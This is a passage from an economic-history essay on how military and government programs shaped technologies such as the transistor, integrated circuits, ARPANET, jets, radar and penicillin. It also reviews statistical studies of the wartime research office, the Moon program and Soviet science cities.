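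An Army-funded group at Purdue University was close behind Bell. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, repeats a story in which William Shockley, who led the Bell team, anxiously asked an Army official whether Purdue had already found the same effect. The answer was that it had not, but was probably only six months away. If the official was right, the transistor would have arrived only half a year later without Bell, and lists of government inventions would now include it.

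AT&T then let almost anyone use the transistor. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) describes this as a bet that other companies' improvements would be worth more to the telephone business than royalties. Mowery adds that AT&T was wary of dominating a new industry because the Justice Department had brought an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and that the 1956 settlement led it to license its patents at nominal rates. The suit may therefore have been one of the government's larger contributions to semiconductors.

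In the 1950s the armed forces funded several approaches to making electronics smaller and more reliable. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which worked but was obsolete by the time it finished because transistor production had improved. The Army Signal Corps put $26 million into "micromodules". Another Army laboratory and the Navy each worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics.

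None of these programs produced the integrated circuit, in which all the parts of a circuit sit on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government funds, though the company knew the military was interested. Soon afterwards, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a version that was practical to manufacture.

Private customers were skeptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its System/360 computers, according to Slomovic, though Ruttan writes that the System/360 did use them. In 1962, NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile. These two decisions took the circuits into large-scale production.

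| Year | Total shipments of integrated circuits | Shipments to the government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

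Meanwhile, integrated circuit prices were falling fast. In May 1964, when the government was still buying most of the output, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) ran an item on whether a price war had begun. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

The government's orders helped because producers learned by producing. Mowery reports that costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a fall from $20 to $1 takes between 8 and 13 doublings. The first few cost a customer little because total output is still tiny, but the product is then too expensive for ordinary customers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described this deadlock, in which users wait for a cheaper component while its makers wait for users. An order from the Air Force broke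 the deadlock without anyone having to persuade IBM to buy.

A promise to buy also differs from a research grant in that officials don't have to pick a team, and usually an approach, before anyone knows what will work. Officials awarding grants in the 1950s picked wrongly. A buyer only has to specify what the device must do. The military wanted low weight, low power use and few failures, and could leave the method to companies. Mowery writes that the prospect of large contracts worked "similarly to a prize", so that Texas Instruments risked its own money.

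The two kinds of spending also reached different companies. Most federal research contracts for semiconductors went to established electronics manufacturers. In 1959 new firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received 22 percent of these contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales.

Slomovic describes other useful features of procurement, drawing on an earlier study by the economist Richard Levin. The government paid high prices for the first units and paid as work progressed, which gave small companies cash. Military engineers reported back in detail on what failed. The services also wanted a second supplier for each part, so companies had to teach one another how to make their products.

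History of Computer Communications, an online history of the field, calls government support for integrated circuits "essential to market lift-off". By the end of 1965 the industry had shipped $140 million worth of integrated circuits, and the government had bought $111 million of that. Private purchases alone did not total $140 million until the spring of 1967. As a rough estimate, government purchases put the industry about 16 months ahead on its learning curve, assuming private customers would have bought the same amounts without them.

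Without government orders, private buyers would not have bought the same amounts, because those orders had already brought down the prices they paid. The true delay could therefore be many times longer. On the other hand, a dollar bought more circuits in 1967 than in 1963, so private buyers caught up sooner in units than in dollars. Even with yearly figures this good, the estimate depends mostly on a guess about how soon a company like IBM would have changed its mind.

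The government was a very large customer for semiconductors in 1960, but Ruttan somewhat overstates its role. Ruttan puts defense purchases at almost 80 percent of all sales that year, while the official figures in Slomovic's paper put the government's share at 48 percent, its highest in any year from 1955 to 1977.

### ARPANET and its rivals

The government commissioned the internet directly. In the 1960s, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was paying for expensive computers at universities, companies and government laboratories. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, wanted many people to be able to use one machine from a distance. In 1966 ARPA brought in Lawrence Roberts to connect the computers at seventeen of these sites.

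The network, ARPANET, used packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces, sends them separately over whatever routes are free and reassembles them at the other end. Paul Baran had developed the idea at RAND. Several of the university researchers disliked the plan when Roberts presented it in 1967, but ARPA paid for their computers, so Roberts could insist. A Massachusetts company, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, had the basic system in place nine months after winning the contract. Some centers were slow to connect, so Roberts hurried them by promising a public demonstration in October 1972. The demonstration persuaded doubters in the computer and telephone industries that packet switching could be a commercial technology.

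ARPA tried to persuade AT&T to take over ARPANET, but failed. This is probably Ruttan's best evidence that private firms would have been slow to build anything similar. A military communications agency took charge of the network in 1975 and at one point planned to replace it with a new military system. In 1982 the agency decided instead to split off a separate military network, and put $20 million into helping with the transition.

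The National Science Foundation later built a network to link university supercomputer centers, and this became the internet's backbone. Commercial users could not fully join while the government ran it, so officials handed it over to private operators by the mid-1990s. Netscape released an easy-to-use browser in 1994, about 25 years after the first ARPANET connections. ARPA's officials and the network's designers had not expected the process to take that long, or people to use the result mainly for personal and commercial email.

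Brauer thinks all this shows much less than Ruttan supposed. Licklider published his paper on people and computers working together in 1960, two years before ARPA hired him, and Brauer argues that he would surely have pursued the idea elsewhere and that scientists would have wanted to share data in any case. Brauer also asks whether the internet would have been just as good if the government had given the money to the National Science Foundation in the late 1950s. This is a fair objection to the claim that the internet needed military funding, but not to the claim that it needed public funding, since the foundation is also a government agency.

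Brauer also makes the more damaging criticism that Ruttan left out other civilian and European networks. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently invented packet switching in the mid-1960s. A French government team under Louis Pouzin built a packet network called Cyclades in the 1970s, and telephone companies in several countries soon offered packet services to businesses. With so many groups at work, a delay of ten years seems too long for computer networks in general. ARPA may have had more influence on their design. The telephone companies preferred to control connections within the network, while the internet's designers left most of that work to the computers at either end, which made it easy for anyone to add a new use. But the French engineers had similar ideas, so ARPA was not the only source of this design.

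### Aviation and the dispute over credit

Critics of Ruttan draw most heavily on the history of flight. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a 2015 essay by José Luis Ricón, begins with George Cayley, who in 1799 sketched an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and separate propulsion. Private experimenters followed him over the next century. In 1898 the US War Department gave $50,000 to one of them, Samuel Langley, whose machine crashed. The Wright brothers, using their own money, flew in December 1903. Ricón points out that if Langley had succeeded, it would now be easy to claim that the government invented the airplane, and anyone who disagreed would have to argue that the Wrights would otherwise have done so.

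The jet engine has a similar history. In Britain, Frank Whittle built a prototype with backing from private investors after the Air Ministry judged his proposal too radical. In Germany, Hans von Ohain built one in a garage and then found support from an aircraft manufacturer. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body, considered jets in 1923 but rejected them because of their fuel use and maintenance. Brauer concludes that the military was more a "technological Luddite" than a hero.

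Early military jets burned a lot of fuel and needed new engines often. Ruttan reports that it took manufacturers and air forces more than a decade of use to make jets efficient enough for airlines. Boeing doubted that sales of a jet airliner would cover its development costs, but it won an Air Force contract for a tanker plane that paid for much of the work behind the 707. The 747 grew out of Boeing's losing design in a competition for a military transport. As with the transistor, private inventors came first, and the military paid for the long, expensive work of turning a working device into a competitive product.

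NACA's record is more mixed. Its engineers designed an engine cover that cut drag by 60 percent, and they tested and improved every American plane that fought in the Second World War. But manufacturers in California preferred a laboratory at Caltech that the Guggenheim family's foundation had endowed. When Caltech asked the government to pay for a bigger wind tunnel, one official reported that it was asking only because the local manufacturers, who would benefit most, were unwilling to pay. The manufacturers later built their own tunnel, a small example of how the prospect of public money can discourage private spending.

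Brauer also suggests that military buying may have steered aviation in the wrong direction. Zeppelin's civilian airships had carried about 40,000 passengers by 1914, but the First World War hurt their prospects because they were easy to shoot down. The general point is good, and Ruttan did not pursue it, but the example is weak. By the late 1930s airliners were more than twice as fast as airships, and it's hard to believe passengers would have put up with slower travel for long.

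The economist Mariana Mazzucato drew a stronger conclusion than Ruttan from much of the same history. Her book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) argues that governments took the early risks behind many modern technologies, including the internet, GPS and touchscreens that Apple later combined in the iPhone, and that the public should therefore receive more of the profits. According to the Nintil essay, Mazzucato writes as if there would have been no progress without the state, while Ruttan writes as if progress would have been slower. American Compass' *The indispensable and effective role of public policy* sides with Mazzucato, noting, for example, that public funding covered roughly a quarter of Bell Labs' transistor work.

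Much of this dispute is about how to divide credit, which has no good answer when a product needed both public and private contributions. The internet might not exist in its present form without ARPA, but it also needed cheap computers, which would not have existed without private companies. Each side can truthfully say that its contribution was necessary, but if each gets credit for everything that depended on it, the shares add up to more than 100 percent. A government deciding what to fund needs to know what would change if it spent a bit more or a bit less. Public money covered a quarter of Bell's transistor work, but that doesn't show what difference the money made, because AT&T might have paid for the work itself.

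### What else the money could have bought

In *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, Higgs accepts most of Ruttan's conclusions about military programs speeding up technology but finds them unsurprising, since lavish government spending on military jets will naturally bring commercial jets sooner. For Higgs, the important question is whether the gain was worth the cost, which Ruttan never measured. He quotes Ruttan's admission that the military programs "imposed very heavy opportunity costs on the U.S. economy", meaning that the people and money could have been put to other uses.

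How much this matters depends on what the money was for. Slomovic notes that such criticism ignores that the government was spending to defend the country. If the Air Force would have bought Minuteman missiles anyway, cheap integrated circuits were an added benefit, and the right comparison is with guidance computers made from older parts. But someone who proposes a similar program today for the sake of the technology has to count its full cost. Ruttan did not claim that military spending was an efficient way to get commercial technology.

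Higgs's own alternative is no better supported. He would rather the government did less, and he expects free markets to keep supplying inventors with promising ideas. Nobody has observed such a world either, and AT&T's lack of interest in ARPANET is evidence against his expectation.

### Whether military buying could do this again

Ruttan doubted that the military would play this role in the future. By the early 2000s, its purchases were a much smaller share of the economy than during the Cold War. The Pentagon had stopped trying to keep several rival contractors in business, and mergers cut the number of very large ones from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. Ruttan also thought that the armed forces had turned to shorter-term needs, and that officials no longer had the freedom Leslie Groves had as head of the Manhattan Project to commit large resources to an unproven technology.

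The government's share of semiconductor purchases fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 6 percent in 1973, and manufacturers lost interest in its special requirements. With so small a share, it couldn't influence the industry as a sole buyer could. In 1979 the Defense Department started a program to develop very fast chips for weapons, and the program's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Slomovic reports that Intel refused to take part, partly because it feared security restrictions on what it could sell. By 1988 Intel was about to release a commercial chip with over a million transistors.

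Ruttan forecast mostly incremental change and slower productivity growth, but expected molecular biology to produce the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. This exception fits awkwardly with the rest of Ruttan's argument because molecular biology owed little to war. The research relied for more than three decades on money from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the government's energy laboratories and private foundations before drug and farming companies took it up. Much of it came from the kind of agency that lets researchers propose their own projects. When the American and Soviet militaries became interested in biological weapons, they had to go to university and health laboratories for the expertise.

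### What a case history can establish

Ruttan thought that narratives were then a better guide than statistics to what military research had done for the economy, and he doubted that rigorous statistical evidence was possible. His view is plausible for some questions. Documents and dates can show that the Navy picked light water in 1950 and that Shippingport followed from it, or that Texas Instruments built a circuit with its own money because it expected the military to buy. A regression on total defense spending would miss both. Narratives are good at showing how a program had its effect, the order of events, and which designs people passed over.

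How much later a technology would have arrived without a program depends on how hard other people would have tried to develop it. Few documents record this, particularly if the program hired those people or its success discouraged them. This is why Edwards and Flamm could plausibly estimate a delay of a decade for computers, and Brauer could dismiss a similar estimate for the internet, though neither side had measured the delay.

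The choice of cases adds a bias that better documents would not fix. Higgs observes that Ruttan seems to have picked the six technologies because the government was already known to have been important in them. Brauer names some technologies that civilians developed and the military adopted, such as the shipping container. He also mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program of the 1980s, which had cost a great deal without producing a general-purpose technology.

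Tracing what became of a list of programs is fairer than starting with a successful technology and looking for its government origins. The military's attempts to shrink electronics in the 1950s provide a small sample of such programs. There were five research programs, and none of them invented the integrated circuit. A historian who instead worked backwards from the integrated circuit would find the Minuteman missile and the Apollo computer, and would conclude that the government was indispensable.

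## Statistical studies of the Second World War research effort and the Moon program

Economists have studied the American research effort of the Second World War and the race to the Moon by comparing many places or technologies, including ones the government did not fund. This method lets them avoid studying only the famous successes.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It compares growth and not levels, so it doesn't matter if the funded counties started ahead. In a hypothetical example, a county with research contracts goes from 100 patents a year before the war to 180 some time afterwards, while patents in similar counties without contracts rise by 50 percent. The first county would probably have reached 150 without the program, so the estimated effect is the other 30 patents, a 20 percent increase over 150.

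The estimate is right only if funded and unfunded counties would have grown at the same rate without the program. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the two groups grew at the same rate for years beforehand. The estimate also requires that nothing else affected growth in the funded counties at the same time, and that the program did not affect the unfunded counties. If inventors moved from unfunded counties to funded ones, for example, the estimate would be too high, because the move would raise growth in the funded counties and lower it in the unfunded ones.

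That last condition is especially hard to meet with general-purpose technologies. If a program made integrated circuits cheaper for every factory in the country, funded and unfunded counties would gain equally, and the estimated effect would be zero. The method is therefore better at detecting steering than at measuring national benefits, and it can't show how much later a technology would have arrived without the program.

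### How the wartime research office worked

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) began in June 1940, when the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee to apply science to weapons. At first the committee's eight members were its entire staff. Its spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in 1942–43. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD spent a total of $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, which led to nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents.

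Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile weapons programs began with civilian specialists and military officers discussing a problem from the field. The specialists then drew up a plan that listed possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on plans every week and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve an urgent request on the spot. When scientists or materials ran short, radar, fission and penicillin were among the programs that had priority.

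The committee surveyed the staff and equipment of American universities in the summer of 1940 to find contractors. It preferred institutions that would need the fewest new people and facilities, because that was fastest. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Each contract specified an objective but left the method to the researchers. They usually started work weeks or months before the contract was signed.

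OSRD also took responsibility for getting devices into use. One of its offices found manufacturers to make enough units for a field test, which could mean a single radar set or thousands of rockets. Military testers often misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field with it.

### Radar and penicillin

The basic science of radar was well known before the war. The Navy, the Army and a private laboratory near New York had experimented with it, but equipment using microwaves (very short radio waves) was too primitive for military use. In the fall of 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a compact device that generated powerful microwaves. MIT's Radiation Laboratory started work that November with about 20 scientists, and by January they were testing radar sets on the roof. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and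 supported work on more than 100 radar systems.

The researchers had expected to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies had experience with such equipment. Manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn, and the researchers went to the factories as their designs moved into production. By 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar, more than five times OSRD's total spending.

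OSRD made microwave radar practical and plentiful within a few years, and trained several thousand people in a field that had hardly existed in 1940. Credit for inventing radar belongs to others, particularly the British.

Penicillin also came from Britain. Alexander Fleming reported its effect on bacteria in 1929, and an Oxford team purified it a decade later. The team could not make enough for human trials or get British drug companies to do so in wartime, so one of its leaders, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help in 1941.

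The medical committee of the Office of Scientific Research and Development backed two ways of making penicillin. An Agriculture Department laboratory worked on getting more of it out of the mold while drug companies worked on production. Nine companies, two universities and the department also tried to synthesize it. The committee had to persuade reluctant companies to work on natural penicillin. It passed information among them, negotiated antitrust waivers and organized clinical trials, but the companies paid for their own work. The War Production Board, a separate agency, later recruited 20 firms to build large plants.

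Treating one patient with penicillin took about a million units. In 1942 companies made 40 million units a month, enough for 40 patients. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for almost 650,000 patients, and the cost of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to under $1. Penicillin is a better example of acceleration than many of the program's other successes because the discovery was a decade old and companies still needed persuading to produce it, since they had little to gain from patents on a known molecule. They might well have agreed to produce it eventually without that persuasion, but probably not by 1945.

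The program to synthesize penicillin failed during the war, though what chemists learned from it helped them develop new penicillins in the 1950s. It was insurance in case production from mold failed, but it allegedly also made companies slower to build plants, since a synthetic drug could have made the plants worthless. A second team can discourage the first, whereas in the simple model of waiting times it can only bring a solution sooner.

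### What happened to American patenting

*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020; final version 2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD funded to study the agency's effects on later American innovation. It compared the United States with its wartime allies, and American counties with one another.

By 1970, American patenting in the technologies OSRD had supported was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France, according to *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the draft. This comparison partly addresses the concern that OSRD picked fields that were about to grow, because electronics was growing abroad too. The war damaged Europe's economies more, but that would probably have reduced patenting in most fields, not just OSRD's.

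In the United States, patenting jumped during the war in the counties and technologies with the most OSRD funding. It fell back to its prewar level when the war ended, then began a long climb. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an American Economic Association interview with both economists, Gross describes this pattern in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is located. Patenting there was stable for about ten years before the war and roughly doubled near the war's end. It fell after the war and then grew again, while patenting in other Massachusetts counties generally stayed flat.

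OSRD deliberately chose places with good laboratories, so the funded counties were ahead from the start. Gross agrees but replies that their lead was not growing before the war, which is what the method requires.

Most of the later growth seems to have occurred in counties that already patented heavily in the same technologies. The program therefore strengthened existing centers more than it created new ones, and widened the gap between regions. It also affected manufacturing. In communications and electronics, having twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65 percent higher local employment in the 1970s.

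This is good evidence of steering, because the shift lasted at least 25 years after the funding stopped and did not appear to the same extent in comparable countries. It is harder to know how much of the shift OSRD's own research caused. Growth resumed only after a pause, and by then the Cold War had brought new military spending on electronics, including the purchases of computers and integrated circuits that Ruttan described. The growth is partly a result of the program if that spending went to places like Middlesex because OSRD had built up skills there, but not if the Air Force would have built an electronics industry there anyway.

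The patent figures are much weaker evidence of acceleration. More patents in communications do not show that any particular device came sooner, and people who moved into communications stopped working on something else. Total American patent applications fell by nearly half between the start of the war and 1943.

Comparing counties can also miss the effects of people who took their skills elsewhere. Frederick Terman of Stanford ran OSRD's radar-jamming laboratory at Harvard, which had about 800 staff. After the war he returned to Stanford and became one of the people most often credited with building up Silicon Valley. In a county-level comparison, the spending would appear in Massachusetts and some of the benefit in California, which would lower the program's estimated effect.

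### The space race

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used a similar method to study NASA's spending and found "only modest economic effects". Their main difficulty was that NASA was in a hurry and gave contracts to companies that already had the technology it needed, and those companies might have grown anyway.

To identify the technologies that spaceflight required without relying on NASA's choices, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program. Soviet engineers had to solve the same problems, but their choice of technologies didn't depend on what American firms were good at. Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for the technical terms in these reports. This showed which industries in which counties had worked on space technology before the space race.

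As Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, explained in an earlier draft, they combined three comparisons:

- the years before 1958 with the years after it
- local industries with many space-related patents and local industries with few
- the two industries that received 89 percent of NASA's contractor spending, transportation equipment and electronics, and the rest of manufacturing

The third comparison controls for anything that helped all manufacturing in the places with relevant patents. The data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before the space race, the industries that later benefited had grown at about the same rate as the others. Kantor and Whalley also defined space technology using NASA's own patents and got similar results, so favoritism toward promising firms may have mattered less than they feared.

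In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published article, Kantor says that industries with relevant prior experience grew by about 35 to 50 percent relative to the others in employment, output and capital. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighboring counties. The industries that grew did not become measurably more productive. Whalley notes that a general-purpose technology should have larger effects after a couple of decades, once other firms have learned to use it. However, the effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much larger than those in the 1960s.

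Kantor and Whalley also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar of government spending. In the published version it is about 0.3, so a dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents of output. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for ordinary government spending.

The 2023 draft put the multiplier at 1.6, more than five times as high. In the interview, Whalley gives only the lower figure and doesn't mention the revision. One step in the draft's calculation seems to overstate the multiplier. It scaled up value added, which is what a factory itself adds, to total output, which also includes the parts and materials it buys. Manufacturers' total output was roughly twice their value added at the time, so dropping this step would cut 1.6 to about 0.8. Some other change must explain the rest of the drop. The draft also used the same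 output figures to estimate a 77 percent annual return on NASA's spending, and there is little reason to rely on that estimate now.

The revision matters less for the main conclusion. In both versions, NASA's research contracts raised output no more than the same amount spent on something else. The draft's figure was 1.6, compared with a typical figure of 1.8 for other local government spending.

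### What the space study could have missed

Kantor and Whalley's study covers only manufacturing and NASA's payments to contractors. They point out that it leaves out research at universities and at NASA's own centers, which may have been more basic and produced more spillovers. Universities employed only 1.7 percent of the program's workforce in 1965, while contractors employed about 90 percent. The study also excludes benefits to other countries and to service industries.

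The productivity measure is based on the value of what factories sell, which is also a problem when a technology's price falls quickly. If a factory learns to make twice as many circuits with the same staff and competition halves the price, its sales don't change and it appears no more productive. The benefit goes to its customers, many of whom are in other counties. The previous section gave reasons to think that orders for Apollo and the Minuteman missile made integrated circuits cheaper in this way. A comparison between counties would largely miss that benefit, especially since the data lump chips together with all other electrical equipment.

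Kantor and Whalley partly addressed this by comparing whole national industries. The industries that worked for NASA grew larger after 1958 but, again, no more productive. This comparison captures spillovers between places, but not benefits that spread to all industries, and it doesn't fix the problem with prices. The study is therefore strong evidence against large local spillovers from the Moon program, but weaker evidence against a national benefit from cheaper electronics.

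### Why the two programs had different results

| | Wartime research office | Space program |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | 19 divisions for weapons and devices, plus medicine | Two industries received 89% of contractor spending |
| State of the technology | Known science, little practical experience | Mostly existing technologies, combined and hurried along |
| Patents | Most industrial firms kept theirs; the government took those from the big university laboratories | The government owned them unless NASA waived its rights |
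| Who did the work | Universities and firms, with over a third of the money at MIT and Caltech | Mostly private contractors |
| Main results measured | Patents and employment | Output, employment, capital and productivity |

Some of the contrast comes from what the economists measured. Both programs increased local employment for decades, but Gross and Sampat's main evidence is about patents, while Kantor and Whalley's most negative finding is about productivity. Nobody has shown that OSRD made the industries it supported more productive than they would otherwise have been.

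The difference in breadth helps explain why OSRD could change the overall mix of American patents, but it doesn't explain why transportation equipment and electronics, which NASA funded heavily, got no measurable productivity benefit.

Kantor thinks this is because the Moon program combined existing ideas and sped up their development without producing new knowledge, and that a program of basic science might have had larger spillovers. OSRD doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it also concentrated on applications. Sampat cites the OSRD results as evidence that applied research can have long-run economic effects. A better explanation may be that OSRD's technologies were new to the people working on them. Few engineers had built anything with microwaves in 1940, and thousands had by 1945. NASA was adding to an existing industry, since military missile programs had already trained a large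 aerospace workforce by 1961.

#### Patents and secrecy

Patent ownership is another possible explanation, because contractors who own their inventions have a reason to develop them for other customers. NASA's founding law gave the government the rights to inventions made under its contracts, though NASA could waive them and did so more and more freely through the 1970s. OSRD usually let industrial firms keep the rights to their inventions. But some OSRD contracts favored the government, including MIT's radar contract, and Middlesex County, where MIT is located, is the best-known example of postwar growth. So government ownership alone can't prevent lasting effects, at least when the people who did the research are free to use what they learned.

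Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a harsher restriction, the US Patent Office's wartime orders to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. Inventors under these orders could not receive a patent or disclose the invention, and had no right of appeal. In computers and communications, which included radar, the orders covered between a quarter and a third of applications from 1942 to 1944. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945.

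Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without OSRD contracts accounted for most of the effect. Large firms did not react more strongly than small ones, which is evidence against the explanation that firms switched to trade secrets instead of inventing less.

The secrecy orders also delayed inventions that built on the secret ones. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was soon released. Among firms outside OSRD, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for field and for patents without secrecy orders. The gap came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, so Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was missing, though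 the ideas were not permanently lost. New terms from secret patents were almost absent from the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogs, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

The secrecy orders had no detectable effect on citations to OSRD contractors' patents. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. So secrecy seems to have done the most harm to outsiders who worked on the same technologies as the program.

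These findings make it more plausible that restrictions on using an invention can reduce a program's spillovers. They also complicate the wartime results. If secrecy pushed firms without contracts out of radar and electronics, some of the later gap between funded and unfunded counties may come from damage to the unfunded ones. On the other hand, the orders probably reduced American patenting in these fields overall, so the divergence from Britain and France happened in spite of them. (Britain had its own secrecy program.)

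#### What happens when the money stops

The programs also differed in what followed them. After 1945, engineers who had worked on radar found new military and commercial customers for electronics. NASA's contractor spending fell by more than half between 1965 and the mid-1970s. But the industries with relevant prior experience received roughly as much extra NASA money after the Moon landings as before, so a lack of continued funding can't explain why they didn't become more productive. It may matter more that they still had the same customer, with similar needs.

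The Soviet Union provides a better test of what remains when funding ends. During the Cold War, its government created or developed 95 "science cities" in what is now Russia, mostly for military research, and moved scientists there from elsewhere. It chose sites for secrecy and ease of control rather than economic prospects. State support stopped abruptly after the Soviet Union collapsed and partly resumed for only 14 of the cities in the 2000s.

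Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, compared science cities with Russian towns that had been similar when the government chose the sites. The science cities now have better-educated residents and more patent applications. According to the economists' summary for CEPR, a European research network, skilled workers there earn about $250 a month more and less-skilled workers $100 to $120 more.

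Most of these results hold when the 14 cities that still receive support are excluded. But the estimates for patents and for research and computing jobs shrink considerably, which suggests that some inventive activity depends on current funding, while the educated population tends to stay. Schweiger and colleagues rule out that differences in the use of public resources explain the lasting effects, since the science cities' municipal budgets resemble those of the matched towns.

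The Soviet science cities show that a secret military program can have lasting local effects even in places with no natural advantages. The government moved researchers to these cities permanently, while most NASA money went to companies building equipment. This fits the wartime evidence, since OSRD put much of its money into university laboratories full of young scientists. But the Soviet government took the science cities' researchers from other cities, so comparing towns can't show whether the country as a whole gained any inventions.

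### Whether mobilization made industry more productive

OSRD was a small part of a much larger mobilization, and the economic historian Alexander Field argues that the mobilization as a whole hurt productivity. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output per unit of labor and capital combined) fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941.

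At those rates, productivity in 1948 was about 9 percent lower than in 1941, and about 27 percent lower than if the earlier trend had continued. Field's comparison assumes that the trend would have continued, which is debatable because the 1930s were so unusual. But even if the trend had been only 1 percent a year, productivity in 1948 would have been about 15 percent below it.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, blames sudden changes in what factories made, shortages, hoarding and interrupted production. Workers and managers learned a great deal about making particular weapons, but the country stopped making most of those weapons around the end of the war, so what they had learned was of little further use.

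Wartime productivity is very hard to measure. Field gives the example of a factory that switches from B-24 bombers to the larger B-29. Its costs fall steadily while it makes each model, so it appears to be improving almost all the time. But the B-29 cost about three times as much on average. Whether the factory became more productive overall depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s, which could not be determined from market prices. Government economists during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field's main estimate avoids much of this problem by comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods, although some economists, including Robert Gordon, remain unconvinced.

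Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that government orders raised productivity at aircraft plants, especially those already working close to capacity. The plants improved their methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism. This need not contradict Field. Ilzetzki measured the number of aircraft made per production line, and a line can become much better at making one model of bomber while industry as a whole loses productivity from repeated changes of product.

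Field studied the effects of turning most of American manufacturing over to war production, while Gross and Sampat studied a research program that cost far less, so his argument is not a direct objection to their results either. It may help explain why OSRD's effects lasted when those of most wartime production didn't. Knowledge of microwaves was useful for many more products than knowledge of how to assemble a B-24.

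The Moon program looks more like the bombers. A few companies built a small number of very specialized machines. The NASA center that managed the rockets told contractors to give up mass production "with acceptable errors" and get every part right the first time. That made sense with astronauts on board, but it didn't much help companies that wanted to make cheap televisions.

Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts that few wartime production methods were useful afterwards, with atomic energy perhaps the most important exception. But he suggests that success in the war may have made engineers more confident and companies more willing to invest in engineers' ideas. One of his examples is his own father, a rubber chemist who filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications per year before the war and 1.8 per year after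 it. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents drew on specific wartime discoveries, and thinks the growth of his father's company was probably the main reason for the increase.

Rockoff also suggests, more convincingly, that the war may have improved the reputation of science and made the country more willing to pay for it. Gross and Sampat note that the government disbanded OSRD after the war but that its work inspired a broad expansion of public research funding. They consider this arguably OSRD's most important effect. A comparison between funded and unfunded counties can't measure this effect because the new funding was available across the country.

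## Directed and open research funding compared within the same agency

Comparing the wartime research office with the space program can't show how much central direction mattered, because the two differed in too many other ways. A few agencies have run directed and open funding side by side under similar rules, which removes many of these differences. Economists can also compare applicants who won funding with very similar applicants who didn't.

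### Near-winners and near-losers

Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because reviewers try to pick the applicants most likely to succeed. Regression discontinuity reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Suppose 100 firms apply for 20 awards and reviewers rank them. The firms ranked 20th and 21st are probably almost equally good, but the money runs out after the 20th. If 18 percent of the firms just above the cutoff later get a patent, and 10 percent of those just below it do, the award probably raised the chance of a patent by 8 percentage points.

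The method fails if someone can move a favored applicant above the funding cutoff. Economists check for this by looking for an unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff, and for differences in age, size or past success between near-winners and near-losers. Even a valid estimate applies mainly to middling applicants, not the best ones. As with comparisons between counties, the estimate will be too high if winners gain at the losers' expense.

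### The Air Force's two kinds of competition

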